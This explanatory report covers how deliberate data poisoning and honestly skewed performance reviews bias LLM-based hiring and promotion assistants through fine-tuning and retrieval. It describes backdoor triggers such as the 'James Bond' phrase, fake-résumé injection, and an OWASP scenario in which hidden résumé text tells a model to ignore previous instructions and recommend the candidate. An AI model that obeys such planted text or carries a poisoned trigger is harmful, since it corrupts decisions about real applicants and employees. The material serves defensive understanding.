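# Poisoned and skewed data in hiring and promotion models: how fine-tuning sets and retrieval stores produce lasting biased recommendations

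## Data poisoning, skewed records and how a hiring model uses company data

Some employers use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help decide whom to hire and promote. The model may summarise an employee's record, compare applications or rank candidates for a post. To be of much use to a particular company, it needs that company's data. The company can train the model further on old records, let it look records up when someone asks a question, or do both.

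Faults in company records can pass into a hiring model's advice whether the model learns from the records or retrieves them. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate manipulation of this data to change the model's behaviour, for example by slipping false reviews into a personnel database. *Skewed records* systematically misstate one group's merit although nobody tampered with them, as when managers in good faith rate one group slightly too low year after year. The resulting recommendations can look much the same, but a company that mistakes one problem for the other will probably fix the wrong thing.

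### A fictional firm

A made-up firm illustrates the difference. It has 2,000 employees, half in group A and half in group B. The example works the same whether the groups are men and women or younger and older staff. The two groups perform equally well, but group B's recorded review scores are 0.2 standard deviations lower on average. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean.

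That gap is too small to notice in a single review. If ratings run from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of half a point, the gap is a tenth of a point. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average member of group B falls at about the 42nd percentile of group A instead of the 50th.

The firm built its HR assistant by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model on past reviews. The assistant also retrieves those reviews when a manager asks, for instance, which engineers are ready for promotion. The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, and the skew in real reviews would have to be measured. Because the firm is invented, its true performance levels are known, so a lasting gap between the groups' recommendations has to be an error.

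### From raw text to an HR assistant

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. These probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

The first stage is pre-training, which the glossary of NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's report on attacks against machine learning, describes as the stage where a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. Nobody has to mark the right answers, because the next word in the text serves as the right answer. The training program shows the model the start of a passage, checks what probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of that probability. If a passage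 continues with "promoted" and the model gave the word a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the error is about 0.69.

After pre-training, a model can continue text well but does not answer questions reliably. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and norms, typically using sample instructions with good answers and people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers may gather this material from many people, and NIST lists these stages among those that poisoning can affect.

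The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Here the firm's own records come in. The firm might turn each old review into a pair, with the description of an employee's year as the input and the manager's rating as the answer. (To save money, it might train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original ones alone.) As before, training moves the weights towards whatever the record contains, and it never compares the record with the work the employee did. If managers rated group B a tenth of a point too low, the model that best predicts their ratings will also rate group B too low, provided something in the input lets it tell the groups apart. This could be a proxy, a permitted field such as a school or a career gap that partly reveals who belongs to which group.

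### Looking records up

The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents that the system fetches from a store. NIST notes that this lets an operator change the information a system uses without retraining the model. This is convenient for a firm that writes new reviews every year.

Systems usually find relevant documents by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a simplified example with two, the question "Who has led a difficult project?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a review that praises someone's handling of a product launch has (0.6, 0.8), and a review about punctuality has (−0.6, 0.8). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For lists scaled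 to length 1, like these, the cosine is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The launch review scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the punctuality review scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the system fetches the launch review.

In the firm's assistant, the whole process runs like this:

1. In advance, software cuts the reviews into passages, computes an embedding for each, and saves both in an index. This is the retrieval store.
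2. A manager types a question, and the software computes an embedding for that too.
3. The software picks the passages whose embeddings lie closest to the question's, perhaps five or ten of them.
4. It pastes those passages into the model's input, next to the question and the firm's standing instructions.
5. The model writes its answer from everything in that input.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so if the firm deletes a review from the store, the next answer won't use it. If the review was used in fine-tuning, it has already changed the weights, and deleting the file does not reverse the change.

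The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, argues in *Development-time threats* that a repository used for RAG should have the same safeguards as training data, because both are used to control how the model behaves. This fits the HR assistant well, since its reviews are used in both ways. One bad review can shift the weights during fine-tuning and then turn up again as evidence when a manager asks about the person.

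### Kinds of data poisoning

Under NIST's definition, data poisoning requires an adversary who controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. Attacks differ mainly in the adversary's goal.

The crudest form of data poisoning aims to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it can make the model effectively unusable. In an early case from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate email. A simpler method is label flipping, which attaches wrong answers to training examples, such as swapping "promote" and "do not promote" in personnel files. Label flipping is of little use to someone who wants to influence promotions quietly, because it may require changing a large percentage of the data and the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy checks.

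Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for a few chosen cases, such as one candidate, while leaving its general performance mostly unchanged. An attacker who can set the labels only has to insert several records with the wrong label. Researchers have mostly studied the harder clean-label version, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Employees are in a similar position when they write self-assessments but someone else gives the rating.

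Subpopulation poisoning, which targets everyone who shares certain features, is the most worrying variant for discrimination. According to NIST, the effect extends to all cases in the subpopulation, and the attacker needs minimal knowledge of the model and a small number of poisoned records, proportional to the subpopulation's size. An attack on people in one office who returned from parental leave should therefore take far fewer records than an attack on the whole of group B. NIST describes targeted attacks in general as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for defending against subpopulation poisoning.

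A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the first published attack of this type, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. In text, the trigger can be a word or phrase, so a hiring model with a backdoor might recommend anyone whose CV contains a particular unremarkable phrase.

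According to NIST, a backdoor attacker needs control over both the training data and the input at the moment of use. Controlling the input is a serious obstacle in many settings, but hardly one in hiring, since applicants write their own CVs. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that backdoors are also difficult to find by testing, because the model may behave normally until the trigger appears.

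An attacker can also tamper with the model's weights directly, for example by publishing a doctored pre-trained model for others to build on. NIST calls this model poisoning. Researchers have found that backdoors planted this way can persist after a downstream user fine-tunes the model, so a firm could inherit one even if its own records are clean.

### Where OWASP and NIST file the problem

OWASP's 2025 ranking of the ten most serious security risks for applications that use large language models splits this subject between two entries. The entry on data and model poisoning covers manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data "to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". Retrieval falls mainly under *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, whose first attack scenario involves recruitment. An applicant hides white text on the white background of a résumé, telling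 the model to ignore previous instructions and recommend the candidate. The screening system stores the résumé, including the hidden text. When a recruiter later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the model follows the hidden instructions and recommends the applicant.

OWASP labels that scenario data poisoning. NIST classifies attacks on a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, which covers attacks through material that a model reads while in use. Its reasoning is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so whoever controls a document may be able to give the model instructions. A retrieved document can also do harm without any instructions if it contains false information about someone. Both classifications are defensible, but OWASP's is more useful for an HR department, where the same performance review may be used as training data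 and later as a retrieved document. This report therefore counts tampering with the retrieval store as poisoning.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. Data and model poisoning ranks fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP. The article adds that poisoning can manipulate recommendations and business decisions. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, reports that the poisoning entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by the training provider HackerDNA, lists the points of entry as pre-training, fine-tuning, the creation of embeddings, retrieval, and any continuous learning pipeline that takes in content without validation. A firm that retrains its assistant on each year's reviews without checking them first would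 be exposed at the last of these points.

Both entries ranked one place higher in 2025, but the drop is weak evidence that either risk has declined. Invicti explains that a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the ranking, and the rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Poisoning slipped only because another risk, giving models too much freedom to act, moved above it. Incident counts are also a weak guide here. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's view that the public count understates the top-ranked risk, prompt injection, because teams work hard to block it. Poisoned personnel files are probably undercounted too, in their case because a company may never discover the poisoning.

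### Why skewed records are a different problem

Some people use the word "poisoning" for more than attacks. OWASP's 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings includes unintentional poisoning, and its companion entry on data poisoning lists merely unverified training data as a source of biased output. One argument for this broad usage is that a false rating affects training in the same way whatever the motive behind it. Another is that an engineer who guards a data pipeline wants to keep out bad records of every kind.

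The narrow sense is more useful for hiring and promotion, so "poisoning" below always implies intent. Someone who poisons data may still have access and may adapt to the firm's defences, whereas managers who unknowingly underrate group B are not trying to evade anyone.

Skew and poisoning also typically differ in how much of the data they affect. At the fictional firm, the skew slightly shifts reviews across group B, which is half of the workforce. Poisoning tends to be concentrated, and NIST notes that attacks on generative models may need only a relatively small portion of the dataset. Suppose an attacker wants to lower group B's average by 0.2 standard deviations and can alter 20 of its 1,000 reviews. Each of the 20 would have to drop by 10 standard deviations, or five points, which is impossible on a scale that spans four. If the attacker could alter 200 reviews, a drop of one standard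 deviation each would be enough. An attacker with access to only a few records therefore cannot imitate a general skew by lowering the average, and has to teach the model something narrower, such as a trigger or a pattern that fits a small subgroup.

Poisoned and skewed data differ most in their remedies. A firm with poisoned data can, at least in principle, find the altered records, restore them from a trustworthy copy, and retrain or replace the model. A firm with skewed records has no clean copy to restore. NIST explains that methods for cleaning training data rely on poisoned examples being different from regular ones, but in this case the regular examples are themselves skewed. An integrity check would also miss the bias, because every review is exactly what the manager wrote. The firm needs better evidence of how people performed, or something else to train the model on.

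The line between poisoned and skewed data is not always clear, because it can depend on intent. A manager who knows that reviews feed the assistant, and marks down a rival's team so that the assistant will pass it over, is poisoning the data. If the manager did the same out of spite, without thinking of the assistant, it would not be poisoning. The reviews could be identical in both cases, so reading them would not show which had happened.

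### Measuring the gap

Three measures describe how differently a system treats two groups. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's candidates who are chosen. The *selection ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so 1 means equal rates. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap in percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes.

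Suppose the firm's assistant recommends promoting everyone whose recorded score clears a fixed cut-off, and 10% of group A clears it. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above group A's average. Group B's recorded average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, so the cut-off is 1.48 standard deviations above its average, and about 6.9% of group B clears it.

| | Employees | Recommended | Selection rate |
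|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |

Group B's selection ratio is 6.9 / 10.0 = 0.69, and the demographic parity difference is 3.1 percentage points. Both figures are useful because either can mislead alone. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 91% and 90%, but the ratio is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second.

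Neither measure identifies a cause. A ratio of 0.69 could come from poisoned data, skewed records or, in a real company, an actual difference in performance. The fictional firm's groups perform equally well, so its shortfall comes entirely from the reviews. 31 members of group B miss a recommendation they would have received if the records were accurate.

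## How skewed performance reviews become training labels

The fictional firm's gap of 0.2 standard deviations was an assumption. Studies of real workplaces report average gaps of roughly zero to 0.3, depending a good deal on what managers rate and which groups researchers compare.

### Gender and ratings of "potential"

The most detailed evidence on gender comes from Benson, Li and Shue's (2022) *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, which covers 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Supervisors at the chain used a Nine Box grid, a common tool, to score each employee from 1 to 3 on past performance and on future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance score and 21% less likely to get the lowest. However, they were 28% less likely to get the top potential score and 12% more likely to get the lowest.

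Potential scores counted for more than performance scores in promotions. A step from 2 to 3 in potential was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in the annual promotion rate, compared with 3 points for the same step in performance. The chain promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women each year, and women's lower potential scores account for about half of that gap.

In *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2025) report a gender difference in potential scores of 0.083 points on the three-point scale. That is about 0.14 standard deviations of men's scores, somewhat less than the skew at the fictional firm.

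Later records suggest that the managers were wrong to rate women's potential lower. Compared with men who had the same two scores, women earned higher performance ratings the next year and were less likely to leave, but their potential scores stayed low. Benson and colleagues also considered whether managers had inflated women's performance scores out of kindness, which seems unlikely because employees never saw the scores. In a subsample of 1,062 sales workers, whose performance could be measured more objectively, women outsold men relative to centrally set targets but still got lower potential scores.

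The gender gap in potential scores may exist partly because managers used the scores to keep people. Men were more likely to quit, especially after the chain passed them over for promotion, and managers gave higher potential scores to employees they thought might leave. Controlling for managers' ratings of that risk removes 12% to 14% of the gap, according to the appendix by Benson and colleagues. A model trained on these "potential" scores would therefore learn a mixture of promise and risk of quitting.

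### Studies that find little skew

Ratings of overall performance usually show a much smaller gender gap. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, analysed the 2021 reviews of 20,199 employees at a multinational wholesaler based in Europe. Men scored 0.05 standard deviations higher on performance and 0.22 higher on potential. They also cite a 2015 meta-analysis that pooled earlier results from 93 samples, covering 95,882 people, and found a performance gap of 0.04.

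Neither gap at the wholesaler remained statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between its 43 subcompanies. One possible reason is that women more often worked in subcompanies where managers rated everyone harshly. The ratings predicted promotion about equally well for men and women, so there was no sign that the company held women to a different standard after the review.

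This is fairly reassuring about the individual managers, but less so about the data. If women do cluster in the subcompanies that rate severely, a model trained on the pooled records can learn to mark down everyone who works there. Women would then get lower scores on average, even though no manager treated men and women differently.

Managers' performance reviews include written comments as well as numerical ratings. Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) examined both at a Fortune 500 technology company in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*. Correll says in *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, that the bigger biases appeared in comments on personality, future potential and who counted as exceptional.

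Reviewers' word choice can be skewed even when they must pick from a fixed list. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *From dependable to panicky* summarises a 2019 study of 4,344 leadership assessments at the US Naval Academy, where evaluators chose from 44 positive and 45 negative traits. When women did not fit the image of a tough, decisive leader, evaluators used gendered clichés to explain their shortcomings. A language model trained on reviews learns from such words as well as from the scores, so a firm that only compares average ratings by gender can miss this bias.

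### Race, and how to tell bias from real differences

The average gaps by race are larger. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) pooled the largest set of studies to that date and found a gap of 0.27 standard deviations in favour of white employees. That figure covers both supervisors' ratings and data from personnel records, and it cannot show by itself whether the ratings were biased, which researchers have debated for decades.

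One approach is to see whether the gap shrinks on objective measures, such as units produced or scores on a job-knowledge test. If supervisors are biased against Black employees, their ratings should show a larger gap than the objective measures do. *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, by McKay and McDaniel, reviews three earlier meta-analyses that made this comparison, by Ford and colleagues (1986), Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002), and Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003). A fourth meta-analysis, *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, compares white employees with all others. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring white employees.

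| Meta-analysis | Gap in subjective ratings | Gap on objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Roth and colleagues, quality of work | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Roth and colleagues, quantity of work | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Roth and colleagues, job knowledge | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| *Fairness in Personnel Selection* | 0.28 | −0.01 |

These results are hard to reconcile. Some of the comparisons are small (the objective figure for quantity of work comes from three samples with 774 people in total), and "objective" measures cover very different things. McKay and McDaniel note that ratings tend to show the larger gap on aspects of work that depend less on cognitive ability, while objective measures show the larger gap on knowledge and training. Which type of measure shows the larger gap overall therefore depends partly on which aspects of the job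 a researcher counts. In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, Stauffer and Buckley (2005) re-examined the evidence and called it a mistake to believe that supervisors' ratings are free of racial bias.

An objective measure can also reflect unequal treatment. Linos, Mobasseri and Roussille (2024), in *Intersectional Peer Effects at Work*, studied 9,037 new hires at a professional services firm. Black women whose first team had more white colleagues were later more likely to be labeled "low performers" and reported fewer billable hours. A junior employee's hours depend partly on who assigns the work, so a label that accurately reflects low hours could still be weak evidence of low ability.

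Another approach compares raters of different races. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white raters gave higher ratings to white employees and Black raters gave higher ratings to Black employees. The corrected correlations between race and rating were similar in size, at 0.18 for white raters and 0.22 for Black raters. If everyone were judging the same work without bias, the rater's race would make no difference. This is decent evidence of bias in at least one group of raters, although only 14 studies included Black raters, and Black and white supervisors may not have been rating the same people. In workplaces, the effect was more likely where Black employees were a small share of the staff.

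A subtler test compares how closely ratings follow objective performance in each group. Across 25 studies, *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* found a closer match for Black employees than for white ones. This test would miss the skew at the fictional firm, because taking 0.2 off every rating in group B preserves the order and spacing of those ratings and so leaves the correlation within the group unchanged.

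The retail chain study probably has the most informative design. It follows people with equal ratings and compares how well they do afterwards. But it still relies on later ratings by managers, who may share the bias. If they do, the comparison will tend to understate the skew.

### Why training copies the skew

A training label is the answer that a model learns to reproduce, which at the fictional firm is the manager's rating. Let t be an employee's true performance in standard deviations, and let g be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Leaving out random noise, the recorded rating r is

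r = t − 0.2g

A model that predicts r perfectly gives every member of group B a score 0.2 too low.

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, meaning records not used in training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples instead of learning a general pattern, but it does not catch the skew, because the same managers wrote the held-out reviews. The skewed model would even score better than a fair model that predicted true performance exactly, so a developer who chose between them on test results would reject the fair one. The fair model's predictions would match the records for group A but be 0.2 above them for everyone in group B. Its squared error would be 0 for half the employees and 0.04 for the other half, or 0.02 on average, while the skewed model's error would be 0.

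Splitting the test results by group makes the fair model look even worse, because all its apparent errors are scores for group B that seem too high. Comparing the two groups' average predictions would show the 0.2 gap in the skewed model, but not whether that gap was a mistake.

The same thing happens when a language model learns to write a verdict in words. Suppose 30% of each group deserves the verdict "ready for promotion", but managers wrote it for only 20% of group B, and nothing in the input separates the employees they overlooked from the rest. Under the logarithmic error used in pre-training, a model that gives the verdict a probability of 0.2 for members of group B has an average error of 0.500, while a model that gives the correct probability of 0.3 has an average error of 0.526. Training therefore pushes the probability down to 0.2.

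More data of the same kind will not correct the skew. Random errors by individual managers tend to cancel out over thousands of reviews, but a systematic deduction remains, and a larger dataset lets the model estimate it more precisely.

### Why deleting the group field is not enough

An obvious response is to remove the field that records group membership. This would work only if the remaining fields contained no proxies.

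Suppose the firm deletes g and trains a linear model, which adds up the remaining fields with a weight on each. Together, the proxies explain 80% of the variance in group membership and are otherwise unrelated to merit. The model also has other fields that measure merit and are unrelated to group. The surviving gap follows in four steps:

1. Let ĝ be the best linear guess of g from the proxies. "Explains 80% of the variance" means that the variance of ĝ is 0.8 times the variance of g.
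2. The model is still trying to match r = t − 0.2g. The proxies tell it nothing about t, so their only use is to stand in for g, and the best available deduction is 0.2ĝ.
3. The gap this creates is 0.2 times the difference between ĝ's average in group B and its average in group A. Because g is always 0 or 1, that difference equals the covariance of ĝ and g divided by the variance of g.
4. The error in the best guess, g − ĝ, is uncorrelated with ĝ, since otherwise a different weighting would give a better guess. The covariance of ĝ and g is therefore just the variance of ĝ, and the difference in averages is 0.8.

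The remaining gap is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Deleting the field has removed only a fifth of the skew.

With two groups of equal size, ĝ averages 0.9 in group B and 0.1 in group A. The average deduction is therefore 0.18 in group B and 0.02 in group A. Some members of group A now lose points too, because their records resemble those of group B. A man who took a long career break to look after a parent might be one of them.

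Under the earlier promotion rule, with a cut-off that 10% of group A clears, about 75 of group B's 1,000 members are promoted when the gap is 0.16, compared with 69 with the group field in place and 100 with accurate reviews. Deleting the group field therefore helps 6 of the 31 people who had missed out.

The result depends on the proxies being otherwise unrelated to merit. If a career break also affected someone's current skills, it would be a legitimate input to the model, and separating the two effects would be much harder. Under the same assumptions, a more flexible model keeps at least as much of the gap, because it can pick up combinations of fields that a linear formula misses.

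### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of proxies in hiring comes from a Reuters investigation, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built software to score job applicants from one to five stars. They created 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

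By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to common technical skills because so many applicants listed them. It favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

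Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but the people who spoke to Reuters said the models could still discriminate in other ways. We would expect this from the proxy calculation, because neutralising a few of the 50,000 terms leaves many others that partly reveal gender.

The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said the models also often recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results, though people often retell the story as if sexism were the tool's only flaw. It is unclear how much the tool affected anyone. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

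The case also does not show exactly where the bias came from. Dastin says the models learned patterns from old résumés but does not say what outcome they were predicting. Past recruiters may have undervalued women, or the models may simply have learned what a typical applicant looked like in a male-dominated field. Researchers can separate these possibilities in an experiment because they know what the fair answer would have been.

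### The FairCVdb experiment

FairCVdb is a synthetic dataset of 24,000 résumés, balanced by gender. Each has a short biography, structured information such as education and experience, and several versions of a suitability score, including an unbiased one and one with a deliberate gender bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (September 2026), Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained scoring models only on the biased scores, as a real employer would have to, and kept the unbiased scores to check the results.

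Their models took each biography as an embedding, produced by one of nine embedding models that ranged from older word-based ones to two from OpenAI. They ran everything on both the original biographies and scrubbed versions without names, pronouns or titles. They also trained separate models to predict gender from the same inputs. To measure the harm, they took the 100 candidates with the highest unbiased scores and counted how many of the men and how many of the women were also in the scoring model's top 100. The table shows the range across the nine embedding models.

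| | Original biographies | Scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting gender | 97–99.5% | 74.5–80% |
| Best men who reached the model's top 100 | 90–98% | 78–86% |
| Best women who reached the model's top 100 | 35–47% | 61–71% |

With the original biographies, more than half of the best women dropped out of the top 100, while nearly all of the best men stayed in. The models' top 100 contained only 19 to 25 women. Scrubbing the biographies helped a lot, but with every embedding model the best women were still less likely than the best men to make the top 100.

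These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys chose each model's settings partly for fairness, penalising differences between men's and women's predicted scores. An employer that cared only about matching past ratings could well get a larger gap.

The experiment also shows how misleading it can be to test a model against biased labels. Among the models using original biographies, the one with the GloVe embedding matched the biased scores most closely, with an average error of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it found the smallest share of the best women, 35%. With scrubbed biographies, the model with the larger OpenAI embedding had the worst error, 0.087, but found the largest share of the best women, 71%. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys warn against treating this error as a measure of correctness, because it measures fidelity to the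 biased labels.

The gender predictions from biographies give a rough idea of how realistic the 80% in the proxy calculation is. With two equal groups, a yes-or-no guess that is right with probability a in each group explains (2a − 1)² of the variance in membership. The 75% to 80% accuracy on scrubbed biographies therefore corresponds to 25% to 36% of the variance, and the 97% accuracy on original biographies corresponds to about 88%. The fictional firm's 80% falls between the scrubbed and original figures. The 25% to 36% is a minimum, since a model can use degrees of confidence that a yes-or-no guess discards.

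Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried adversarial training. They added a second output to predict gender and trained the shared part of the network to make that prediction fail. With original biographies, this raised the share of the best women found to between 49% and 69%, but scrubbing the text still produced more balanced selections. Combining the two methods gave mixed results, depending on the embedding. All the résumés were synthetic, so the effects may differ in size for real applicants, whose CVs contain less predictable clues to gender.

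### Missing outcomes

An employer might try to avoid biased ratings by training the model on later outcomes, such as how well people did after promotion. But these outcomes exist only for the people it promoted, so it cannot know how the rejected candidates would have performed. The problem is worse in hiring, because the firm has no performance record at all for rejected applicants.

Some datasets hide the lack of outcome data for rejected applicants by treating rejection itself as an outcome. A model that learns "hired: no" as "unsuitable" treats a past decision as a fact about the applicant. It then predicts what the earlier recruiters would have decided, including their mistakes.

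Using data only on the people who were chosen creates a different distortion. Suppose the fictional firm promotes everyone above its cut-off, and each person performs as well in the new job as in the old one. Members of group A needed a true performance of at least 1.28 standard deviations above average, while members of group B needed 1.48 to make up for their lower ratings. The promoted members of group B will then have an average performance of about 1.92, compared with about 1.75 for group A. This difference is a useful warning that the firm set the bar too high for group B.

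The averages are an imperfect guide, though, because they also depend on how many outstanding people each group contains. It is better to compare the people who only just got promoted. At the fictional firm, the weakest promoted members of the two groups differ by exactly 0.2, the size of the original skew.

Firms rarely know which of the people they promoted were borderline cases. Benson and colleagues used changes in the number of openings over time and across roles, because the extra people promoted when more posts are available are likely to be borderline. They concluded that borderline women did better than borderline men, but the estimates are imprecise. In their 2025 appendix, promotion was associated with a change in the next performance rating of +0.034 points for these women (standard error 0.027) and −0.018 points for these men (standard error 0.021). Neither figure is statistically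 distinguishable from zero.

Company records also lack the future outcomes of people who leave. At the retail chain, low-performing men were more likely to quit than low-performing women, which raised the average performance of the men who remained. This made it harder to detect that women were outperforming their ratings. Departures could have the opposite effect at another company. If capable women left because they kept missing promotions, the remaining women would look weaker in later records, and a model trained on those records would have no data on how the women who left would have performed.

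## How fine-tuning absorbs poisoned examples

An attacker usually controls only a small part of the training set, so research on poisoning has focused on how few examples can change a model and whether anyone testing the model would notice.

### Early attacks on fairness and on instruction tuning

Most early poisoning research aimed to make classifiers less accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans, Biggio and Castillo instead tried to widen the gap between two groups' outcomes without much loss of accuracy.

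Their attack has two nested calculations. The inner one trains a classifier on the clean data plus a poisoned record. The outer one adjusts that record to make the trained classifier score as badly as possible on a separate set of clean records. For this scoring, the attacker counts "yes" as the right answer for everyone in the disadvantaged group and "no" for everyone in the favoured group. The classifier therefore scores worst when it rejects the disadvantaged group and accepts the favoured one.

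The poisoning attack was tested on synthetic datasets of 2,000 records and on data about 6,167 offenders in Florida, where the classifier predicted re-arrest. The poisoned classifiers treated the groups more unequally than clean ones did, while the effect on accuracy was smaller. An older attack that targeted only accuracy widened the gap between groups much less.

The attack also worked when the attacker could not see the target model and had to design the records using a substitute model. But this version became erratic above a poison rate of about 20% and reduced accuracy enough to be easily noticed.

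On the synthetic data, the gap grew because the classifier wrongly accepted more people from the favoured group. It wrongly rejected fewer people from the disadvantaged group, so a company that checked only for those rejections would miss an attack like this.

These classifiers were tiny and used at most 18 facts about each person. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied language models in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out tasks described in words. The researchers trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (weights) on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of them.

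The poisoned examples linked a trigger phrase, "James Bond", to positive verdicts. Wan and colleagues then tested the models on 13 tasks outside the training set. With enough poisoned examples, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. As few as 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the data, could produce a consistent effect. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

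Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made over twice as many of these errors as the smallest model. The attack could also work with correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would have no reason to reject.

An HR assistant may summarise reviews, rank applicants and draft feedback. Examples planted in the data for one of these tasks could affect the others.

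### Fake résumés on job platforms

*Fake Resume Attacks*, by Yamashita, Tran and Lee (2024), is the early study closest to real recruitment. They poisoned career prediction models, which predict a person's next employer from their past ones. Job platforms can use such predictions to recommend employers to job seekers and candidates to recruiters. The data came from about 20,000 real résumés, roughly half in technology and half in business.

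The researchers used software to generate fake career histories in which each job move resembled moves real people had made. They added these histories to the training data and compared how often a target company appeared in a user's top ten recommendations before and after the attack. The table gives results for technology résumés and NEMO, a career prediction model developed at LinkedIn.

| Fake résumés added | Small target companies | Large target companies |
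|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.32 times as often | 1.26 times as often |
| 1% | 4.98 times as often | 1.67 times as often |
| 10% | 23.17 times as often | 3.36 times as often |

At this scale, 1% is only about 100 résumés. The largest multiples are for small companies, which start with very few recommendations, so the absolute increases are smaller than the multiples suggest. Large companies already appear in many real résumés, which dilute the fake ones.

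The attack could also favour particular job seekers. After a 1% injection, people who had never worked for a large company appeared on large companies' shortlists about 1.5 times as often as they did without the attack. A 0.1% injection had little or no reliable effect on these job seekers.

Pushing a company down the rankings was harder than pushing it up. With 1% fake résumés, small technology companies appeared 0.61 times as often, but large ones appeared 0.98 times as often. Yamashita and colleagues gave less attention to demoting job seekers, since attackers would gain little from it directly. Their results are therefore better evidence that someone could use poisoning to get an advantage than that someone could use it to exclude a group.

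Overall accuracy was almost no help in detecting the poisoning. After more training on the technology data, accuracy rose by 1.12% with fake résumés that promoted small companies and by 1.19% without them.

### Who could insert poisoned examples

Yamashita and colleagues assumed that the attacker simply opens accounts, since platforms seldom verify career histories. In 2022, LinkedIn had 1,000 fake profiles of SpaceX engineers. When a platform trains a model on its users' profiles, each user has a little control over the model.

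At the fictional firm, the people with access are mostly insiders. Managers write ratings, employees write self-assessments, and administrators can edit both. The firm may also buy data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that instruction tuning is especially exposed when it uses open-source or human-annotated data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and attackers could infiltrate them. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning public web pages.

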